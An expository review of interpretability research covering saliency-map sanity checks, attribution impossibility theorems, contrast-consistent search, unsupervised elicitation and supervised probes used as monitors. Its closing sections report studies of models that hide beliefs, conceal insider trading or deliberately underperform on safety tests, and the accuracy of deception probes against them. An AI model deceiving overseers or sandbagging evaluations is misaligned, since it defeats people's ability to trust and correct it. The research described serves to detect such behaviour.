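A gradient saliency map shows how fast the network's score would change if each pixel's value changed slightly. A single backward pass from the score to the pixels computes these values for the whole image. The resulting map usually looks noisy.

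Guided Backpropagation makes a cleaner picture by altering the backward pass. Most image classifiers use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at inactive units. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every negative signal.

Suppose a score equals 2 × h₁ − 3 × h₂, where unit h₁ adds two pixels, unit h₂ copies the second pixel, and both units are active. The first pixel's gradient is 2. The second pixel raises the score through h₁ and lowers it through h₂, so its gradient is 2 − 3 = −1. Guided Backpropagation discards the −3 and gives both pixels a value of 2, even though brightening the second would lower the score.

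Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the network's last convolutional layer. This layer consists of many small grids of activations, and each grid responds to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid A_k to get a weight α_k, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero:

map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

The grids are much smaller than the image, so the result is a blurry patch of colour over a region instead of a sharp outline. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this patch by the Guided Backpropagation map to restore the detail.

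Two other methods appear in many of the studies below. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, often a black one, and moves towards the real image in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel.

### Two randomisation tests

Nobody knows what the correct map for an ordinary photograph looks like, so researchers cannot check a map against the correct one. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and five colleagues proposed two tests that do not need one.

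The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. Randomising the whole of a large network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, took 17 steps. A random network cannot recognise anything, so a map that explains how the trained network recognises a bird should change a great deal during the test.

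The second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. On new images, this network did no better than chance, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed when the upper layers were randomised. Integrated Gradients was harder to classify because it multiplies the gradient by the image, and an image multiplied by random numbers is still recognisable. Its result also depended on whether the comparison kept the plus and minus signs in the map. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, soon showed that it passed when the comparison kept the signs.

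The 2018 team compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a neural network. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. The team used a one-layer network to explain the resemblance. In a uniform area such as clear sky, every pixel affects the same pattern of active units and so gets the same gradient. At the edge of an object, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. The network's structure is therefore enough to produce the outline, even with random weights. A person who sees the outline of a bird in the map may wrongly conclude that the network has learned to look at birds.

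A method that fails a sanity check may still be repairable. Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed a simple repair within a year. They computed a map for every possible label and made the labels compete for each pixel, which helped existing methods pass.

### Problems with the tests

A test can also mislead because of its assumptions. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the images used in the 2018 experiments. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight it, but a map for a random network may highlight it too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of this problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

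Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map was known and a random network was unlikely to produce it. In one, they put photographs from two groups of objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. The network reached about 77% accuracy. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both halves of the image for a random one. The two methods also behaved alike when a network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, or whether a rectangle or a circle had been added.

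Guided Backpropagation did well on these tasks, which are positive controls. The evidence is mostly sample maps that the reader has to judge by eye, which is a weakness because the dispute is about how misleading such judgments can be. Still, the examples show that the method depends on the model in at least some cases.

Two years later, Binder, Weber and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the scoring. The usual similarity score for two maps, A and B, includes the factor

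(2 × cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the score is close to its minimum. The test treats low similarity as a success, so a method that ignored the network and printed random dots would get an excellent result. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which probably accounts for part of their good scores.

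Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves some of the network's behaviour intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and strong activations tend to dominate the output of the random layers that follow. Their theorem implies that if one of two equally large groups of units is ten times as active as the other, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. An accurate map should therefore hardly change, but the test would penalise it for that.

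The methods ranked in the opposite order on a different test. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each map marked as most important and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its answer fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method most of the team had helped invent. The team acknowledges that this test is imperfect too, because partly blurred photographs are unlike anything in the network's training data.

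Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the randomisation test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. It narrowed the largest gap between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version drops the comparison between maps. It measures the entropy of a map, roughly how disordered its values are, before and after randomising the whole network:

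(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A faithful method should give a positive number, because there is nothing orderly to explain in a random network. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients. No method was consistently best, and in some settings a few real methods ranked below randomly generated maps. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test and both repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The repairs usually raised the score, but often not by a statistically significant amount.

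Little of the 2018 ranking has lasted, because a low similarity score can come from noise and so is no reason to prefer plain gradients. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, and all the methods that Hedström and colleagues tried passed that check. But all three groups of critics accept the principle behind the tests, that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model, and none disputes the warning against trusting a map because it looks convincing.

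The finding about Guided Backpropagation holds in a narrower form. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) repeats the weight test on another network and again finds that Guided Backpropagation and several related methods are insensitive to the upper layers. Other researchers had by then proved that the maps from such methods converge to nearly the same pattern as the signal passes down through many layers, whatever the upper weights are. This is an approach failure for anyone looking for a fault in those layers, but the maps are not independent of the whole network, contrary to what some people concluded in 2018. Researchers have also put the test to new uses, such as checking whether sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of items from a learned dictionary, give equally convincing results on a random network.

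### An impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Some researchers hoped to avoid such arguments by choosing methods with provable properties. Feature attribution is the general name for methods that give each part of an input, such as a pixel or an applicant's income, a number for its influence on the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on a rule from game theory for dividing a shared payoff, both satisfy two conditions:

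- Completeness: the numbers for all the features add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
- Linearity: if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that these conditions do not help predict what a model would do if a feature changed a little.

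Suppose two lending models use only income, and both give an applicant with no income a 20% chance of approval and Ana a 60% chance. With zero income as the baseline, completeness requires an attribution of 40 percentage points to income in both models. But at Ana's income, the chance of approval is still rising with income in the first model, while in the second it is falling, having peaked at a lower income. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell Ana whether earning more would help.

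The general proof works the same way. You can keep any behaviour close to the input and change the model further away until the attribution takes any value you choose. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the proof can use a model that responds to only one of them.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline has to include inputs outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models also has to be rich enough to contain the bent ones, which is true of neural networks of moderate size. Under these assumptions, take any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, and any rule for guessing between them from the attribution. Let p be the rule's success rate on the least favourable model with the first behaviour, and q its success rate on the least favourable model with the second. Then

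p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

A guarantee that fails in the worst case might still hold for the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a similar local method sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, which is more demanding than testing whether a map highlights the right region.

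Plain gradients and Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the plain gradient gives a reliable answer if the change in the feature is small enough. For larger changes, a researcher can alter the feature and run the model again. They show that this works whenever there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change. In one example, the output can change at most as fast as the input, and the researcher wants to know whether a 5% change in some features can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials are enough to detect the effect of a single feature about 92% of the time. Each extra feature makes a trial less likely to detect the effect, and ten features together take roughly 20,000 trials.

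A second theorem concerns how attribution methods rank features rather than the scores they assign. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no attribution method can produce a complete ranking that is both faithful and stable when the features are strongly correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one, so a faithful ranking may change whenever someone retrains the model.

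### Whether the maps help people find faults

Even an imperfect map could be useful if it helped a person notice that something was wrong with a model. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2020 by asking 54 people to play quality testers at a company selling image classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, each with the model's answer and a saliency map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some of the models had deliberate faults. One had learned to rely on the background, and another had learned from wrong labels.

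| Model | Median rating with gradients | With SmoothGrad | With Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its answers were wrong. When the model relied on the background, most participants noticed that the map highlighted something unexpected, yet some recommended the model anyway. With Integrated Gradients maps, this model's median rating was the same as the normal model's. A separate measurement on a classifier of birds and dogs confirmed that the maps highlighted the background when the network was using it, so the information was available but people did not reliably act on it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that dogs are familiar, and that people might rely more on the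 maps in a field they know less about.

In an earlier experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at saliency maps for networks trained on captioned pictures and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

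In both experiments, the researchers had planted a fault that they knew how to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered the harder case in which the user does not know what the fault might be. The methods were ineffective, especially if the model relied on something hard to see, such as a slight blur. Attribution methods also highlighted such signals in models that did not use them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different way to measure detection, by which some explanations may work even for unknown faults.

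Müller's review covers 68 user studies, 47 of which compared people who saw saliency maps with people who did not. Of the 47, 55% reported some benefit, 30% some harm and 70% some null result. One study can report several outcomes, so the figures total more than 100%. They don't measure how large the effects were, and barely half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis, so many of the null results may come from tests too small to detect a benefit.

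The results depended much more on the task than on the method used to draw the map. The evidence that maps helped was most consistent when people were looking for bugs or biases in a model. In one set of three experiments, maps helped people detect a bias and learn how a network distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, but did not help them work out why a network kept confusing two species of fox. A map can show which part of an image a network relies on, but with the foxes the network was probably relying on the right part. Maps rarely helped people classify images themselves, and sometimes led them to accept a wrong answer from the model. In one study, doctors who saw maps diagnosed disease in some healthy eyes.

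These studies support keeping saliency maps as a quick way to identify possible faults in a model, which someone then has to check by other means. They don't support relying on a map to certify that a model is sound, because in several of the experiments, people missed faults even when they had a map.

### Attribution patching

Researchers also use gradient attribution to find which components inside a language model produce a particular answer. Another method they often use for this is activation patching, an experiment on the model itself. For example, they run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" and save its activations. They then rerun the first prompt, replacing one component's activation with the one saved from the second. If the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" falls sharply, that component carries information about the country.

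The result is a measured effect, but each component needs its own run. A large model has a great many components at every word of the prompt, so testing them all is slow. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects at once with a gradient. Let m be the model's preference for "Paris", a₁ the component's activation on the first prompt and a₂ its activation on the second. The estimate is

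effect ≈ (a₂ − a₁) × ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken at a₁

If the activation is a list of numbers, the products are added up. Doing this for every component takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

The formula assumes that the preference m changes in a straight line between the two activations. That works for small changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues' result on plain gradients would suggest, but can fail badly for large ones. Suppose m equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If the activation goes from 5 to 0, m falls by 1, but the gradient at 5 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Attention layers, which control how a language model combines information from different words, can saturate like this. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied such errors in 2024. They also found components that affected the answer through two routes with nearly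 opposite effects, so a small error in the estimate could hide an important component. They corrected for both problems and developed a way to estimate the probability that they had still missed an important component.

Researchers could check attribution patching because there was a true answer to compare its estimates with. A researcher can use it to pick out the 50 most promising components among thousands, then patch those 50 directly and discard any whose measured effect is small. Testing a random sample of the rest indicates roughly how many important components the estimate missed. No such check was available for a saliency map on an ordinary photograph, which is why the argument over randomisation tests went on for years.

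The method still uses the gradient, but only to predict the result of one specified intervention, for one pair of prompts and one way of scoring the answer. The important components may differ for another pair of prompts. Activation patching has a further limitation, because mixing activations from two prompts can put the model into a state that would never occur naturally, as the partly blurred photographs could in the tests of image classifiers. A list of important components also does not explain what any of them does. Researchers have tried to make the lists easier to interpret by applying the same calculation to the dictionary items of sparse autoencoders, but this helps only if those items mean what they seem to mean.

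Attribution patching shows that the gradient is useful for a narrower question, one that researchers can also answer by experiment. It doesn't show that a person can look at a picture and see why a model gave its answer, which was the original hope for saliency maps.

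## Finding truth in activations without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones without any human labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced it for questions that people cannot answer reliably. A language model that imitates people may repeat their misconceptions, and one rewarded for pleasing them may learn to give answers they don't realize are false. If the model's activations still reflect which statements are true, a probe could read that information directly. But training a probe usually requires labelled examples, and people can't label questions they can't answer.

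Burns and colleagues used logic instead of labels to look for truth. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and the researchers expected few other features in a model's activations to have this property. A short proof showed the following year that this expectation was wrong.

### Contrast pairs and the loss

CCS has four steps:

1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". These two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true.
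2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. Otherwise the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the last word itself.
4. Train a probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, p(x⁺) or p(x⁻), intended as the probability that the text is true.

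The probe's loss on one question is

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything. The second part, the confidence term, prevents this because it is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero. Training minimises the average loss over all questions. The trained probe then answers a question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checking whether the result is above or below 0.5.

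The loss doesn't determine which side means "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one. As a result, even a useless probe scores at least 50%. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky and colleagues, 2023) later removed this last use of labels by using statements joined by "and".

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The main baseline was to ask the model directly and adjust the threshold so that half its answers fell on each side. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

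| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8% |
| Asking directly, with balanced answers | 67.2% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 70.1% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

CCS was four percentage points more accurate than the baseline and about half as sensitive to the wording of the question. Its accuracy was lowest, at 61.7%, on GPT-J, the only one of the six models with the decoder-only design that today's chatbots use.

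Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were not misled, but the balanced accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggested that the activations could contain a correct answer when the output was wrong. But starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models' answers, so the misleading prefix may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unfamiliar.

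The PCA row was an early warning, because PCA did almost as well as CCS without using logical consistency. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most.

### Why other features fit equally well

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other way of sorting the questions into two groups. Suppose someone adds the word "banana" to two of four questions and "shed" to the other two. A probe that detects truth can have the same CCS loss as one that outputs "yes" for banana and "no" for shed.

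| Question | Added word | Truth probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Word probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is seven an even number? | banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is the Sun a planet? | shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, each probe gives 1 to one text and 0 to the other. The consistency term is then either (1 − (1 − 0))² = 0 or (0 − (1 − 1))² = 0, and the confidence term is min(1, 0)² = 0. Both probes therefore have zero loss, but the truth probe answers all four questions correctly and the word probe only two. There are 16 ways to assign "yes" and "no" to four questions, and each has a matching probe with zero loss.

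A second theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. To reverse a probe's answer to a question, subtract both of its outputs from 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, become 0.1 and 0.8. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and in both the most extreme output is 0.1 away from 0 or 1. The loss is therefore unchanged, although the answer has gone from "yes" to "no". (This version of the proof uses a corrected confidence term, since the original one rewarded outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1.)

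The theorems show that these rival probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a simple probe can compute them from a real model's activations or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues needed experiments to test those two claims.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In the first experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points, and also used PCA and a clustering method. On the unmodified prompts, all three methods did well at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With the random words added, their accuracy at this task fell to chance. PCA and clustering sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

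A real dataset is unlikely to contain such words, so the second experiment used a more natural addition to each prompt, a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice on whether the review was positive. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion of the text, but described her as disliking capitalism and always giving the wrong answer about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct answer.

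A probe trained with labels did well throughout. This positive control showed that the correct answers were still in the activations and that the unsupervised methods had picked out something else. It is less certain what that was. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the second experiment may have tracked only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one earlier in the prompt, rather than Alice's beliefs.

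Using a larger model did not solve the problem. A single statement of Alice's view was enough to mislead the methods on both Chinchilla and T5, a model with 11 billion parameters. On a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her view several times before it misled them.

### Low loss and chance accuracy

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already found that CCS can fail without a planted distraction. They trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b with plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. Most had learned to detect the negation, even though CCS subtracts the average activation of each group of sentences to prevent this. In one layer, the average output was 0.990 for sentences without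 a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one, although only about half of each kind were true.

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that preparing the activations better would probably fix that fault. Their main objection is that coherence cannot isolate truth, even if a probe has to obey every law of probability. For example, the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed also add up to 1.

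This example works only if the probe scores the negated sentence by the opposite property. If it applied the same test to both sentences, it would give both a score of zero whenever a truth was little known, and the consistency term would penalise it. A better example is the set of beliefs of a coherent but mistaken person. Those beliefs satisfy every logical constraint that the truth does, and representing them would help a model predict what people write.

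Burns suggested in 2022 that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one represented the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the list could instead be very long, because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing superstitions and the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

### Better tools and larger models

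Some of the trouble with CCS was a tool failure. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one of the two terms of the CCS loss removed. On five datasets where CCS worked well, the confidence term alone gave average accuracies of 81% to 100%, and the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and in a well-made dataset of contrast pairs, truth is often one of those directions. A direction with almost no variation can satisfy the consistency term whatever it means, because both probabilities are close to 0.5 and so add up to about 1.

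Schouten and Bloem therefore measured consistency relative to the amount of variation. This turns CCS into a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. Accuracy stayed about the same. The method also showed that in the datasets where CCS had been unreliable, the members of a pair differed in more than one feature, and a better solver provides no way to pick the right one.

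Consistency under negation does not uniquely identify truth, and this is an approach failure. The proof assumes nothing about model size, so a larger model cannot fix it. A larger model might represent truth more prominently, which would help CCS find it more often, but it would probably also represent mistaken people's beliefs more accurately. Adding a constraint could help in principle if truth satisfies it and the competing features do not.

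### Later attempts with other constraints

The most successful later method drops the probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a team that included Burns, search for a whole set of labels that makes sense to a pretrained model. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels the score

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

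To compute mutual predictability, ICM shows the model every example but one, with labels, and records the log probability that the model gives to the remaining example's label. It repeats this for each example and adds up the results. The constant α sets the balance in the score between mutual predictability and avoiding contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "true". ICM starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

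Models trained on these labels matched models trained on correct labels at judging school mathematics and common misconceptions. ICM was 80% accurate at guessing an author's gender from a blog post, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues at first suspected that the correct labels had leaked into the training data, so they deleted those labels from their files and ran the method again. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code. They also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and it scored as well on average as one trained with human labels.

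ICM failed on a task designed to be impossible for it. Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and without labels the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains both results by proving that methods of this kind work to the extent that the pretrained model already closely approximates whatever produces the correct answers. The supervision comes from pretraining, so if the text a model learned from is consistently wrong about something, a coherent set of labels may be wrong too. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a study of which parts of ICM matter, likewise finds no strong reason to expect such techniques to reveal superhuman knowledge where a prominent and consistent human belief is false.

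In *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) still used activations, but added constraints to CCS. Their probe scores several solutions to the same problem. Solutions with the same final answer must get the same score, and only one final answer can be correct. Across ten datasets, the probe was on average about 95% as accurate as one trained with labels. Without the rule that only one answer can be correct, the probe tended to accept every solution. The rule prevents that kind of failure, but it doesn't rule out Alice, because she would also pick one answer to each problem.

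The broadest test so far is Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tried CCS, PCA, a cheaper relative of ICM and several combinations on data with problems that ordinary benchmarks lack:

- **A more prominent feature.** When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually cost less than five. On politicians' statements, nearly every method sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.
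- **Unbalanced data.** The methods had to pick out malicious computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. No method without labels scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- **Questions without a factual answer.** The methods were about as confident about political value judgements as about mathematics.

Combining many probes, or adding labels from an easier task, sometimes helped but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the model, so the full version of ICM may do better. They warn that a failure in real use could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

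Researchers have therefore kept the unsupervised aim after CCS, but in a weaker form. They can now often get a pretrained model to apply a concept it already has, without having to label examples. They still cannot show that a probe has found what the model treats as true, which they would need to do to catch a model that says something different. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide a belief. Every detector that read activations did much worse on these models than on models told to lie.

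Adding more rules of logic is unlikely to close this gap, because a coherent character obeys them too. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest instead that a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it to do its task. Researchers could test this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. But a model writing Alice's lines also uses its representation of her opinion, so researchers would have to show that the same direction matters whichever character the model is playing.

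## Supervised probes, from doubtful evidence to deployed monitors

Contrast-consistent search failed largely because nothing specified which feature the probe should find. A supervised probe learns from labelled examples, which do specify the feature, but it can still reach high accuracy for the wrong reasons. In 2019 and 2020, researchers studying grammar in language models found that a probe may learn the task itself instead of extracting what the model already represents, and that a model may not use the information a probe finds in it. Both criticisms still hold, but by January 2026 Google was running probes in Gemini, its leading language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

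### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, choosing from 45 categories such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A probe can do this well even if the activations contain nothing about grammar, as long as they identify the word, because the probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun.

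A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random category, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. The assignments follow no rule, so a probe has to learn them one word at a time. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
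| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe has the highest accuracy by a tenth of a point, but it learns random categories almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

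Other researchers have questioned the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that looked the least selective by this measure and the most selective by another, and disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short a description of the labels can be, given the activations, which does not require tuning the probe for selectivity. Researchers still use controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well just by recognising how early in a model's reasoning an activation came from. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat the control.

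### Information that a model does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses it by taking it away. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context:

1. Train a linear probe to detect a property, such as part of speech.
2. Delete from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
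3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest answer.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations and see whether it does worse.

Deleting anything from the activations may do some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest answer | BERT's word accuracy, unaltered | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
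|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT relies heavily on part of speech. A probe can also detect where phrases start, but BERT predicts words about as well without that information. When the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's normal training, deleting phrase starts lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting the property hurt BERT's predictions, although six is a small sample. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end.

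### From representation to detection

These criticisms are good reasons not to infer what a model knows or how it works from a probe's accuracy. They matter much less for a monitor, which only has to flag most cases of some behaviour without too many false alarms. A probe could detect lying from a by-product that plays no part in producing the lie, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash that does not cause the fever.

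Cooney separates two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several for auditing a model, even if they respond to something merely correlated with lying. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. The early criticisms count fully against the strong hope, but the main danger for the weak one is that a correlation in the training data will not hold elsewhere. Control tasks do not test for that, so researchers have to try the probe on data that differ in kind from the training data.

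Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks the cases backwards. A monitor also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive and the false-positive rate is 1%, even a probe that catches every deceptive response will raise about ten false alarms for every correct one.

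### Deception and high-stakes conversations

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues trained a linear probe to detect strategic deception. They instructed a language model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it simple facts to state. The probe learned to tell which instruction the model had received. The researchers left out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement, so the probe had to rely on signs of the model's intention rather than on whether the finished statement was true.

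This simple training transferred surprisingly well. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 in scenarios where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold incorrectly. Correcting it lowered the detection rate from 96% to 73.2%. The error does not undermine the evidence that the probe could rank responses, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

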